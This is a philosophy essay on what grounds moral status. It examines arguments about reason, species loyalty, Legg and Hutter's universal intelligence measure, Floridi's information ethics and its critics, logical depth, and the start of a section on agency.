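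The three conditions are fair for a theory that aims to put all humans above everything else, but they are not all fair to a theory about reason or intelligence. A philosopher who thinks that intelligence brings moral status can accept that intelligent dolphins have moral status, so it is no objection that some nonhumans are intelligent. The demand that all humans have the feature raises the same difficulty as the overlap between species.

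The remaining demand is for an explanation of why the feature matters. The joke about concrete overstates the difficulty here, since reason helps to explain why it is wrong to overrule a patient's decision about her own operation, and skill with concrete does not. But the Routleys also ask why lacking the feature should make a being a mere instrument. This is much harder to answer, because even if we owe more to those who reason, it doesn't follow that we owe nothing to the rest.

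The table also gives the defender some support. The Routleys fault moral responsibility only because some humans lack it, so they seem to accept that it could justify a real difference in treatment. Their own view allows for this, since it pictures moral obligations as a set of rings. Intelligent, social beings who can feel are in the innermost ring and can be owed every kind of obligation, including those that come from contracts. Beings that can feel but aren't responsible for their actions are further out, and trees and rocks further still. Different features matter for different obligations, and the human species is not the boundary of any ring.

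### The cheetah's point of view

In *Etica del respeto a la naturaleza*, the Spanish translation of a 1981 essay, Paul Taylor asks why reason should make humans superior to other animals. A cheetah is faster than any human, an eagle sees better and a monkey is more agile. The usual answer is that reason, creativity and moral freedom are more valuable than speed or eyesight. Taylor asks to whom they are more valuable, and on what grounds.

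Distinctively human capacities are valuable to humans, who could not have built a civilisation without them. But a cheetah that ran only as fast as a human could not survive, so speed is more valuable when judged by what is good for cheetahs. Humans may be better than monkeys at mathematics and worse at climbing trees, but we prize mathematics more because of the kind of life we lead. Taylor concludes that using only human standards of merit to show that humans have more merit assumes what it is meant to prove.

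The philosopher James Sterba adds that most animals would not be better off with our abilities. A cheetah would presumably need something like hands to use a human mind, and with hands in place of paws it would lose its speed and no longer be a cheetah.

Taylor separately argues that being the only creatures who can act morally does not make humans morally superior. Moral standards apply only to beings who can be good or bad. A lion can be neither, so it is not morally worse than a saint.

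All this counts against anyone who thinks humans are simply the best animals. It counts much less against Kant, who thought a rational being has dignity however well or badly it reasons, and did not treat reason as a talent at which humans beat other species. Taylor separates merit from the worth a being has regardless of merit, and says people don't lose that worth by being poor pianists or bad cooks. To refute Kant, he would have to show that reason can't be the source of this worth, and the cheetah example doesn't show that. Taylor thinks having a good of one's own is enough, which would give every plant the same worth.

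David Schmidtz, in *Are All Species Equal?* (1998), suggests that Taylor may be the one begging the question. If whales, dolphins and apes have cognitive abilities too, someone who values those abilities is not just favouring humans. Schmidtz thinks it would be at least as arbitrary to decide in advance to value only what all living things share. He adds that a cheetah and a chimpanzee differ in speed only by degree, whereas a chimpanzee can feel and a tree can't, which looks like a difference in kind. The last example is good, but it supports sentience more than reason.

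In *Species Equality and Moral Theory*, James Anderson asks what would make one species superior to another, and Schmidtz describes Anderson's ingenious answer. A plant can be healthy, a pig can be healthy and feel, and Socrates can be healthy, feel and reason. Anderson thinks Socrates's capacities are superior because he has all of the pig's and one more. We don't have to decide whether thinking is better than feeling, since Socrates can do both.

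But Socrates doesn't have everything a pig has. A pig has a much better sense of smell, and a cheetah runs much faster than he does. When each animal can do something the other can't, we have to decide which ability counts for more, which again raises Taylor's question of whose standard we are using.

Even if nobody can show that humans are superior, it doesn't follow that all species are equal. Schmidtz points out that their value might not be comparable at all. He also thinks species equality has an absurd result, because it would make vegetarians wrong to think that killing a cow is worse than killing a potato.

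### Cages, classrooms and capacities

To rank a human above a chimpanzee by ability, we also need to know what each can do. Irvin (2004) argues in *Capacities, Context and the Moral Status of Animals* that abilities depend on surroundings that people usually take for granted. Children develop abilities at school that they would not develop in a war or a famine. The usefulness of an ability also varies from place to place. Contestants on the television programme *Survivor*, who have to build shelters and find food in the wild, discover that physical dexterity helps them more than it did at home.

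Irvin criticizes the common claim, which both Singer and Regan accept, that a typical human life is worth more than an animal's because greater abilities make more satisfaction possible. She considers two ways this could be true. One is that people notice finer differences and so have more preferences. Someone who can't tell a parsnip from a turnip is happy with either. When she learns to tell them apart, she may come to want parsnips and often be disappointed. She then has more interests but may be less satisfied.

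The other way is more promising. People can enjoy love and Dostoevsky, and these pleasures seem to add to simpler ones, since a person who reads novels can still enjoy a mango. But Irvin argues that such abilities make life better only for people who are free to use them. A prisoner in solitary confinement may suffer terribly because she needs company so much, and would perhaps suffer less without that need.

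People usually assume freedom when they judge human lives, but judge animal lives as they find them in laboratories and on farms. Farmers have kept veal calves in small enclosures to stop their muscles developing and keep their meat tender. If someone then says that a calf's life is worth little because the calf can do so little, the wrong of confining it helps to justify wronging it further. Irvin compares this case to that of women whom a regime keeps at home and out of school. The women may have lost some abilities and the satisfactions that go with them, but nobody should conclude that their lives are worth less than men's.

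Irvin also imagines chimpanzees who learn sign language and tool use over several generations, and who might then do better on some tests than humans raised in severe deprivation. But she accepts that a normal mouse is less intelligent than a normal human in any surroundings, and she doesn't claim that a fair assessment would reverse the usual ranking. She also doubts that we would decide to save the dog in the lifeboat instead of the person.

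She suggests that a capacity may belong to an individual and its surroundings together. Her examples don't seem to require this. A sprinter in a small cell can still run fast but lacks the room. The calf is different, because its muscles never grew. Surroundings can hide a capacity or prevent it from developing, but in both cases there is still a fact about what the individual can do now.

A defender of reason could therefore agree with most of what Irvin says and propose to assess every animal in surroundings that suit it. But people would still have to choose those surroundings, and they have mostly studied animals in places built for human convenience. Our estimates of which animals have a capacity can therefore be biased between species even if the definition of that capacity is neutral.

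### Where a standard came from

Even if people came to value reason because they are good at it, this wouldn't show that they are wrong to value it. A violin maker who says that old violins sound no better than new ones has a motive for saying so, but we test the claim by listening to violins. Similarly, we have to judge the claim that reason matters by the arguments for it, whatever first made it attractive.

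The motive matters if the main evidence is that so many people agree. If people would have admired reason whether or not it was a ground of moral status, their admiration is weak evidence that it is one. The complaint about self-congratulation is therefore a good reason to distrust a bare feeling that clever beings matter more, but it doesn't affect an argument that would convince someone with nothing to gain.

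Some arguments for the importance of reason seem to pass this test. It is pointless to promise something to a being that can't understand promises, and an alien with no interest in flattering humans could see this. William French, whom Schmidtz discusses, also argues that beings with more complex abilities are vulnerable in more ways. He means his ranking to reflect what each being can lose, not how admirable it is. If so, it concerns the size of losses, like Ruth's, and not the importance of the one who suffers them. Plumwood similarly doubts that more complex thought makes anyone more worthy of respect. Someone who has a thought about a thought doesn't deserve more of it than someone who has only the first thought.

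If an alien with a different history from ours agreed that reason is what counts, this would show that the theory doesn't particularly favour humans. But the theory might still favour those who can take part in the discussion. Any alien who could discuss moral status would be able to reason, so it would have as much to gain from the theory as we do.

### Loyalty to humans

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams argues that the bias towards humans in our moral thinking is nothing to be ashamed of. In his view, humans are important to us, but neither important nor unimportant to the universe, because the universe has no point of view. When we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are.

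Singer thinks we should look instead at each individual's properties, such as self-awareness or the ability to suffer. Williams asks why self-awareness and rationality should be relevant when being human is not. We value these properties, but we also value being human. If someone says that it is simply better for the world to contain self-aware beings, Williams suspects them of imagining that our abilities are "being cheered on by the universe".

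A set of course notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, answers part of this by pointing out that humans can also judge, from their own point of view, that they are not more important. So Singer doesn't need to appeal to the point of view of the universe any more than Williams does. The properties are also not equally relevant, since pain helps to explain what is bad about being kicked and being human doesn't.

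In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer argues that ignoring or discounting animals' interests because they are not human is, in important respects, like racism and sexism. Williams sees two differences. First, racists have usually felt they had to say more than "he's black", and so have made false claims about intelligence or character, while people who favour humans seldom feel they need a further reason. Second, animals will never demand justice for themselves, as women and oppressed races can. Williams concludes that the only question about animals is how we should treat them, while anyone who thought this was the only question about women would already be prejudiced.

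The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could also treat race as a reason that needs no support. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work, not how they have to work. Grau adds that Williams admits the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans is not a prejudice. Grau reads Williams fairly, but on this reading the difference does little to defend favouring humans, since a racist who stopped making excuses would be no less racist. It also can't matter much that animals don't speak for themselves, since Ella never will either.

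Williams also attacks the way some utilitarians correct for bias, which is to imagine an impartial observer who is aware of all the suffering in the world and equally concerned about all of it. He says this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would destroy the planet if they could. Grau reports that Singer and Savulescu both call this a straw man, because it applies only to a utilitarian who cares about suffering and nothing else. An observer who also shared in everyone's pleasures might want life to go on. Singer and Savulescu's objection seems right. Williams is surely also right that nobody could care equally about every creature and stay sane, but this human limit doesn't make the suffering people overlook any less important.

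Williams ends by imagining visitors from space who are benevolent, reasonable and better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that peace requires removing some of our cultural peculiarities, which they will do painlessly. Some people would collaborate, and others would resist under the slogan "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to an ethical idea we already have, loyalty to one's species. He thinks the question that would then remain is "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research, a site that defends animal experiments, quotes this question in its post *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011).

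Singer has replied that people ask this question in wars and in ethnic and religious conflicts to rally their own group and to make any doubt about the cause look like treason. He says they ask it instead of asking what it would be right to do. This is a powerful reply, because Williams wants loyalty to count as a moral reason, and the same loyalty has led people to support their own side when it was plainly in the wrong.

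The example also shows less than it seems to. Even if we felt no loyalty to our species, we would have good reason to resist the visitors, because they would be changing our lives without our consent. We could make the same complaint if they were human. To test loyalty to the species, we would need a case in which the visitors had the better claim and the only reason to take our side was that it was ours, and few people would find the slogan so appealing in that case.

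Loyalty could still justify some partiality. A father may rescue his daughter from a river before a stranger, but he may not take the stranger's kidney to save her. If loyalty to humans works the same way, it may permit us to save a person before a dog, but it won't justify painful experiments on the dog. Williams doesn't say that it justifies them, and he regards sympathy for animals as part of a humane outlook. Grau, who defends him, finds the case against factory farming "utterly convincing" and allows that an animal could sometimes have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's.

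### What people actually favour

Williams says people already treat being human as a reason in itself, and psychologists have found a good deal of support for this. In *Humans First*, Caviola and colleagues (2022) ran six studies in which 2,217 participants weighed humans against animals. The descriptions varied how advanced the humans' and animals' minds were. Some studies described the minds of particular individuals, and another described what was typical of their species. Most participants put the humans first even when the animals' minds were at least as advanced, which is the pattern Singer described.

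Other things being equal, however, participants gave more weight to individuals with greater mental capacities. They thought mental capacity mattered more among animals than among humans, so they didn't apply the same standard to both. Many thought members of any species should put their own kind first, which is close to the loyalty Williams describes. Some also thought humans were worth more in an absolute sense, a view Williams rejects.

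Children seem to have a weaker preference for humans than adults do. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks and colleagues asked 622 people, children aged five to nine and adults, whom to save when humans and either dogs or pigs were in danger, and varied the number on each side. Many children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and they often chose several dogs over one person. They cared less about pigs, but most still saved ten pigs rather than one human. Almost all the adults saved one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs. The researchers concluded that people probably learn from their society that humans matter far more than animals.

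Neither study was designed to test whether people care more about a creature's intelligence or its ability to suffer. In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, a series of experiments by Sytsma and Machery (2012) found that two things independently affect people's judgements: a creature's capacity for pleasure and pain, and the complexity of its thought and way of life. Sytsma and Machery suggest that this may explain why philosophers have divided into two camps, one emphasising feeling and the other reason. If they are right, each camp has based its theory on only one of the two things that most people respond to.

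We can't tell from these findings which theory is true. If most people favour humans whatever the animals are like, they may be right, or they may have a bias they should try to overcome. Children acquire the preference for humans late, but this doesn't count against it. Young children also tend to judge an accident by how much damage it does. They learn only later to give more weight to what the person intended, and most of us think this is an improvement.

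The findings do matter to arguments that rely on what people think. They make it even riskier to treat the common preference for humans as evidence that intelligence is what matters. The children's answers count against the claim that the priority of humans is obvious to all of us before we are taught it. A philosopher who thinks that only one capacity matters can't appeal to common opinion for support if people's judgments depend on two, as Sytsma and Machery found.

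## Information as the ground of value

There are two ways to answer the complaint that humans modelled the standard of intelligence on themselves. The first is to keep intelligence as the standard but define it without mentioning humans, which computer scientists have done, though not with moral status in mind. The second is to replace intelligence with something that everything has, so that nothing is excluded. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has attempted this by basing value on information.

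### A definition without humans in it

An IQ score shows how a person compares with other people, so we can't use it to judge whether an octopus is cleverer than a crow. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would also work for dogs, flies and robots. They looked for what experts' definitions of human intelligence have in common, settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this idea into a formula.

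In their model, each time an agent acts, its environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is one head. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. We can describe chess or finding food in a forest in the same way.

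An agent's score is the total of its expected rewards in all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule for choosing the next action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
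- V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2 to the power of −K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards for every environment in E, and Υ is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

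There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they think intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations. For example, someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should say 10. A more complicated rule also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next, but an intelligent person wouldn't choose it.

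The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that remembers which actions worked before would score higher, because it would learn a little in almost every environment.

Legg and Hutter say their measure is "in no way anthropocentric", and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) also describes it as non-anthropocentric. The formula doesn't mention any species, and nobody designed it to rank humans highest. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would do particularly well, since much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses. The measure improves on tests that favour creatures who see and handle things as we do.

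### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on its language. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and somebody has to choose it.

Suppose there were only two environments. A squirrel gets the full reward in the first and nothing in the second, and a crow gets the reverse. On one machine, the shortest programs for the two environments are 3 and 5 bits long, so the squirrel scores 1/8 and the crow 1/32. On another machine, the lengths are 5 and 3, and the crow scores four times as much as the squirrel. If moral status rose with the score, switching machines would swap the animals' ranks although neither animal had changed.

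*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the full formula has the same problem. Its main example is AIXI, a purely theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. The paper describes an environment that never gives any reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and gives full reward forever if it is any other. We can choose the weights so that this environment counts for almost everything. AIXI then scores almost 0, while agents that start with a different action score almost 1. The paper also shows that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score on some reference machine.

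A defender can say that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. We could require that a standard machine be able to imitate ours with a short program, but then we would have to choose the standard machine. A defender can also point out that Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and that changing the machine alters the length of the shortest programs by no more than a fixed number of bits, though twenty bits are enough to change a weight by a factor of about a million.

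*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to simplicity that is meant to justify the weights.

The measure is still useful. With any sensible machine, it would probably rank a chimpanzee above a sea slug. But where two animals are good at different things, we may have to decide which things count for more before the formula can rank their intelligence. Taylor raised much the same question about the cheetah and the monkey.

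### Neutral but not relevant

Legg and Hutter define intelligence, and never say that a higher score makes a being matter more morally. They want to build powerful and flexible machines, so they care about consciousness and emotion only if these affect performance. They would even count a huge table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it did well in enough environments. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it would be a strange way to decide whom we may hurt, because a hen's pain would matter only through its effect on how well she pursued her goals.

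A neutral definition of a capacity doesn't show that the capacity is morally relevant, just as measuring colour vision precisely wouldn't show that colour vision is. The same is true of the weights. Even if there is a good reason to prefer simple explanations when making predictions, it isn't a reason to care more about a being that does well in simple environments.

### Pawns and people

Floridi's proposal is much more radical, because he doesn't require a being to be able to do anything. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, he argues that something need only be an information object to deserve some moral respect for its own sake, and that everything that exists is an information object.

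He explains this idea with a chess pawn. If a pawn goes missing, the players can put a cork on its square and carry on. The game depends on a set of data, such as the pawn's colour and position, and a few rules for how it behaves. A pawn moves forward, captures diagonally and can become another piece at the far side of the board. Programmers describe many things this way, by packaging data with the operations that apply to them. A customer's record in a shop's computer is an information object, but we can also describe the customer as one.

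Floridi uses "level of abstraction" for a way of describing something that takes some features into account and ignores the rest. We can describe Mary as a particular person, a woman, a human being, an animal, a living thing or a physical body. As we move along this list, we leave out more of what is special about her, and the description fits more things. The informational level is the highest because it fits everything. Floridi doesn't think Mary is only an information object, any more than she is only an animal.

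### Mary

Floridi also uses Mary in his main argument against Kant, who thought that only rational beings have value as ends in themselves. He supposes that she was born brain-dead. Unlike Ella, who can at least feel pain and enjoy being held, Mary has no mental life and never will have one. Most people think she still deserves some respect. Floridi considers four things that a Kantian could say about her.

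A Kantian could accept that Mary deserves no respect, because she can't reason or act freely. This position is consistent, but it would mean that no one would have moral grounds to object if people disposed of her organs as they liked.

A second answer is that it is at least logically possible for Mary to be a free agent. But it is also logically possible for a chicken to act freely, so this answer would give chickens the same claim.

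A Kantian could also say that Mary is potentially free because she is human, even if something prevents her from using her freedom. Floridi replies that people can lose a potential permanently. A healthy man has the potential to run a marathon, but not after he has lost both his legs. If Mary's condition is irreversible, she is no longer potentially free.

The remaining answer is that Mary would have been free in normal circumstances. Floridi accepts that this is true of her and not of a chicken. But it shows only that she would have deserved respect if things had gone differently, not that she deserves it now. These replies resemble those philosophers have made about Ella, and they fail for much the same reasons.

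Floridi thinks Kant was wrong to value people only for what is special to rational beings. He borrows a distinction from programming between an object's local attributes, which are introduced at its own level, and those it inherits from more general kinds. Freedom is a local attribute of persons, while being alive is an inherited one that they share with other organisms. If Mary lacks freedom, we can still respect her for her inherited attributes.

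The first inherited attribute Floridi mentions is being a living organism that can feel pleasure and pain. This is an odd choice, since someone who is brain-dead can't feel anything. He would have to rely on her being alive, and he accepts that this may fail too. But he thinks even her corpse deserves some respect as an information object. He cites the last book of the *Iliad*, in which Apollo condemns Achilles for mistreating Hector's body.

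### From harm to damage

Once we respect Mary for something she shares with other organisms, we can ask why we should stop at organisms. Paul Taylor would stop there, because he thinks that only living things have a good of their own. Himma (2004), in *There's something about Mary*, quotes Taylor's explanation that such a being can be benefited or harmed "without reference to any other entity". Drought is bad for an oak whether or not anyone wants its shade. Floridi sets out Taylor's argument roughly like this:

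1. Something deserves moral respect if and only if it has intrinsic value.
2. It has intrinsic value if and only if it can be benefited or harmed and its flourishing is a good thing.
3. Living things meet both conditions, and other things don't.
4. So all living things deserve moral respect, and nothing else does.

Floridi thinks that premise 2 is both too generous and too strict. Companies, political parties and some computer programs pursue goals too, so they may also be able to flourish. But if there is a God, God would surely deserve respect, even though nobody can harm God or help God to flourish. Floridi also thinks that the giant Buddha statues at Bamiyan in Afghanistan deserved respect for their own sake, although they weren't alive.

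He concludes that benefit and harm are only the biological form of something more general, enhancement and damage. He therefore changes the argument after its first step:

2. Something has intrinsic value if and only if it can be enhanced or damaged and its existence as the thing it is is a good thing.
3. Everything that exists meets both conditions.
4. So everything that exists has some intrinsic value and deserves some moral respect.

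Floridi's new argument has trouble with his own example. A perfect God couldn't be enhanced or damaged, so premise 2 would still leave God out. Floridi says that having a good of its own should be sufficient but not necessary for a thing to have intrinsic value, which would solve the problem. But premise 2 is stated with "if and only if", which makes it necessary as well.

Premise 3 is harder to repair. Himma objects that Floridi gives no reason to think the existence of every information object is good. He also thinks Floridi suggests, without argument, that damage is morally no different from harm. Someone who already doubts that a pebble matters for its own sake has no reason to accept either claim.

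The move from harm to damage also removes what made Taylor's idea attractive, which is that an oak's own way of living and growing determines what harms it. A block of marble has nothing similar. Carving it into a statue destroys it as a block but improves it as a work of art, and breaking up the statue for gravel ruins a work of art but makes a useful material. Whether the marble is better or worse off depends on whether we describe it as a block, a statue or gravel, and nothing about the marble makes one of these descriptions the right one.

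### Four laws and a minimum

Floridi calls the whole system of information objects the infosphere. By entropy he means the destruction, pollution or depletion of information objects, not the quantity that physicists measure. He proposes four laws:

1. People ought not to cause entropy in the infosphere.
2. They ought to prevent it.
3. They ought to remove it.
4. They ought to protect, extend, improve and enrich the infosphere.

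Floridi says other considerations can override the minimal worth of an information object, so these laws are less demanding than they sound. A person has far more value than a customer profile, and ethics doesn't require us to stop lions from eating zebras. His rule is to respect information objects for their own sake "if you can". He also thinks objects can at worst be worthless, and that only actions and processes can be evil. A nuclear weapon would therefore have some small worth as an object, though using it could be terribly wrong. We could still have an overwhelming reason to dismantle it, which makes the theory less absurd than it first seems.

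To show that the minimum matters, Floridi imagines two worlds that differ only in that someone has destroyed a unique database in the first but not in the second. He thinks the second world is slightly better because it contains more. But he also says it would be silly to call destroying an old copy of a database a moral crime in itself.

The contrast between the database and the copy is puzzling if each object matters for its own sake. A woman doesn't matter less because she has an identical twin, and she wouldn't matter less if she had an exact duplicate with all her memories. We care less about losing one of two copies of a database because we still have the information. This suggests that we value having the information, not the object that stores it. Floridi could reply that the old copy also has a tiny worth, and that uniqueness adds to the database's value. But if uniqueness makes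 most of the difference, we can learn little from the example about the worth that every object is supposed to have.

Even if the second world is better, it doesn't follow that anyone has wronged the database in the first. As Himma points out, people value happiness for its own sake, but nobody has duties to happiness. Many people also value knowledge for its own sake. Mathematicians wanted to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true long before anyone had a use for the answer. This may be a good reason to preserve libraries, but our duty would be to the people who want to know things, not to the books.

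### A person and her description

Himma's best-known objection is that an entity is not the same as the information that describes it. A wooden chess pawn has a location. An information object, as Himma understands it, is a set of statements about the pawn and the rules for moving it. It is abstract, like a number, so it has no location. Mary is likewise different from the set of all truths about her, so respect for one may have nothing to do with respect for the other.

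If this is right, nobody can break Floridi's laws. Someone who smashes a disk destroys a physical object and may prevent people from ever reading what was on it. But the statements that described the disk still exist, just as the number two would still exist if we burned every book that mentioned it. Abstract objects also include descriptions of things that never existed. Himma imagines a woman who died childless but might have had a son. There is a complete description of this possible son, so he would apparently deserve some respect too.

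A defender can answer that Floridi means Mary herself, not her description, deserves respect because of her informational nature. This seems to be the better reading, since Floridi talks about respecting spiders, statues and corpses, and none of these is a set of statements. Himma considers this answer and thinks it doesn't fit Floridi's definition. Even if it does, it's hard to see why our being able to describe Mary as a package of data and rules should give anyone a reason to treat her well. A capacity to feel would give people such a reason if she had one.

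Himma also doubts that the case of Mary supports the theory. People usually treat a stillborn baby with more ceremony than a fetus miscarried early, and they treat both with more respect than a rock. All three are information objects, so being one can't explain the difference. Floridi can appeal to other features, such as life or the capacity to reason, but so can anyone who rejects his theory.

There are also simpler explanations of why we respect Mary's body. Kantians often think that respect for persons includes respect for their remains, and some religious believers think that she has a soul or that God made her. Himma's students often decide, on reflection, that we respect the dead for the sake of their friends and families. None of these explanations is obviously right, but Floridi's argument works only if they are all wrong. Himma would sooner give up Mary's claim to respect than accept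 that we owe something to rubbish heaps and unrealised possibilities. Many people would probably agree, although they would find the choice painful.

### Respect for other reasons

Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, is more sympathetic to Floridi. He agrees that some lifeless objects deserve respect, but denies that an object must have intrinsic value to deserve it. People respect a flag because of what it stands for. We should be careful with a friend's old letters because they matter to the friend. The Buddha statues may have deserved respect because they were sacred to some people and part of the history of many more.

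This explains most of Floridi's examples while assuming much less. It would also explain why the statues deserved more respect than the same weight of loose stone. Brey suggests that Floridi could keep much of his theory by basing it on respect and dropping the claim about intrinsic value. Brey would still call such objects moral patients, but they wouldn't be moral patients in the usual sense, since we would respect them for the sake of people or animals and not for their own sake.

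Brey also asks why everything that deserves respect should deserve it for the same reason. Floridi looks for the most general feature shared by organisms, rocks and works of art, and concludes that they are all information objects. But each could have value for a different reason. Similarly, a doctor, a lifeguard and a translator may all deserve our thanks, but it would be a mistake to look for one service that they all performed.

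Brey also objects that the theory makes everything equal. A human being and a vat of toxic waste have the same value when considered only as information objects. Floridi denies that they are equal overall, because he thinks things have further value at other levels. Brey replies that this further value doesn't come from their being information objects. If the theory covered only what everything shares, it would never help us choose between two things.

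Doyle (2010), in *A critique of information ethics*, argues that Floridi hasn't shown why we should extend the moral community beyond beings that can suffer or have preferences. Floridi writes as if the burden of proof were on his opponents, since he sees no good reason to stop anywhere above the lowest level. He also says that ethics has gradually widened its concern, from citizens to all people and then to animals and plants. Himma points out that having widened our concern before is not a reason to widen it again.

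Doyle seems right about where the burden of proof lies. Reformers who argued that people should take animals seriously could point to something that happened to the animals, such as the pain of a beaten horse. Nothing similar happens to a pebble. It may be arbitrary to exclude something that is relevantly like what we already include, but a pebble is like a horse only in ways that don't explain why we should care about the horse.

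### Grading by depth

Floridi's theory gives everything some value as information. Gnoli (2015), in *The value added of organized information*, proposes to refine it by giving some information much more value than the rest. He distinguishes the levels of matter, life, minds, civil society and cultural heritage, each built on the ones before it. He thinks the later products are especially valuable because nobody could recreate them without repeating the whole process. He gives the highest value to human experiences, which people can pass on in conversation or diaries, and to the collective knowledge that people record before it disappears.

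To compare the levels, Gnoli uses an idea from the physicist Charles Bennett called logical depth. It measures how much computing it takes to produce something from a very short description. In one standard version, the depth of a string of symbols x is:

$$D_s(x) = \min \{\, T(p) : U(p) = x,\ \ell(p) \le K(x) + s \,\}$$

Here p is a program that makes the reference machine U print x, ℓ(p) is its length and T(p) is the number of steps it takes. K(x) is the length of the shortest such program, and s is the number of extra bits we allow. The depth is the running time of the fastest program that is nearly as short as possible. The limit on length matters because any string has a fast program that contains the string and prints it.

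A row of zeros is shallow, because a very short program can print it quickly. A long random string is also shallow, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it, and printing it directly is quick. A table of eclipses for the next ten thousand years is deeper, because a short program could produce it from the laws of motion and the present positions of the earth, moon and sun, but only after a long calculation. Depth is a better measure of organisation than quantity of information, which is very high for random noise.

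Gnoli's proposal explains why it's worse to lose the only diary from a besieged city than a handful of gravel. Someone could also use it to decide what to rescue first from an archive. But Gnoli values deep things because they are hard to replace, and this is a reason to preserve something only if we have some reason to want it. The smallpox virus, for example, is the result of a very long evolutionary process, but few people would regret its loss.

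The proposal is less plausible as an account of moral status. A newborn has hardly any experiences to record, so an archive full of diaries could easily rank above her. Yet nobody should leave a baby in a burning library to save the manuscripts. A second copy of a diary adds almost no depth, since a short instruction can produce it from the first. If people mattered because of the depth of the information in them, it would be almost harmless to kill one of two exact duplicates. Depth also doesn't explain why it is wrong to hurt a hen for a few minutes, since that needn't destroy anything organised.

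Someone would also have to choose the weights, because logical depth doesn't determine how many shallow things are worth one deep thing, or whether depth should count for more than pain. Logical depth also depends on the reference machine and on how many extra bits we allow, much as Legg and Hutter's score depends on the machine.

### What happens to the cut-off

Floridi's theory has a clear advantage. It gives everything that exists some worth, so it doesn't have to explain why a being just below some threshold has none. But a theory can include everything and still rest on an arbitrary property. Everything that exists is an information object, and it also has some effect on other things, or at least some relation to them. Each of these properties would include everything, so we can't use inclusiveness to decide which of them is the source of value. Himma even suggests that mere material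 existence would be a more plausible source than having a description.

A level of abstraction isn't arbitrary if it suits a purpose. Chess players can ignore what a pawn is made of, because the material makes no difference to the game. But a description that suits one purpose may be useless for another. If we want to know how to treat a hen, a description that doesn't include whether she is in pain lacks what we most need to know. Floridi would include pain at another level of abstraction, but then our reason for treating her a certain way comes from that level.

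We also have to decide what counts as one object. A library is an object, and so are its books and their pages. If each has some worth of its own, tearing a page in half destroys one object and creates two. Floridi thinks that whole systems have value as well as individuals, so he can't just count the smallest parts. Brey raises a related problem with tree rings. They can tell us a tree's age only because we have concepts such as a year and a ring, and a Martian might learn something quite different from them. The number of rings is still not a matter of opinion, but the tree itself doesn't determine which facts belong in its description.

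Floridi answers this kind of worry by claiming that reality fundamentally consists of differences that exist whether or not anyone notices them. Brey finds it hard to understand how differences that nobody can know could give anything value. Even if such differences exist, we would still need to know which ones are worth preserving, since every pair of things differs in countless ways.

The largest choice is how much worth to add above the minimum. Floridi gives moral agents the highest value, because they can improve the infosphere and oppose what damages it. This is close to Kant's view, except that everything else also has a small amount of worth. We can ask again why this capacity matters most, how much of it someone needs, and what Ella deserves if she doesn't have it. The minimum doesn't help us answer these questions, because Ella, a moral agent and a pebble all have it equally.

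The minimal value could decide a case only if nothing else were at stake. Suppose a space probe is about to land on a pebble on a planet that nobody will ever visit, and could just as easily miss it. Floridi's theory implies that we would have a slight reason to steer the probe away for the pebble's own sake. This implication isn't contradictory, but neither Mary nor the revised version of Taylor's argument gives us a reason to believe it.

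## Agency as the ground of value

Some philosophers ground moral status in agency, the capacity to pursue goals through action. Anyone who pulls apart a beaver's dam each night thwarts the beaver, but nobody can thwart a pebble, because it isn't trying to do anything. These philosophers think this difference explains why a being matters for its own sake. Agency seems less narrow than intelligence, because many animals have goals, and less empty than information, because most things don't. But philosophers mean very different things by agency, and the theory changes a great deal depending on the meaning.

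### From a thermostat to a person

The simplest form of agency is goal pursuit. A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer, so in a loose sense it pursues a goal. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, mentions minimal views of agency under which bacteria and simple programs that learn from rewards are agents.

Intentional action is more demanding, since the agent must want something, have some picture of how things are, and act because of both. A dog that wants to go out runs to the front door, and if the door is shut it may try the back. It is less clear whether insects do anything similar. *Consider the agent in the arthropod* (Delon, Cook and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a honeybee with an air bubble rising through water. Physical forces alone determine where the bubble goes, while the bee chooses between ways of reaching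 its goal and learns from the results.

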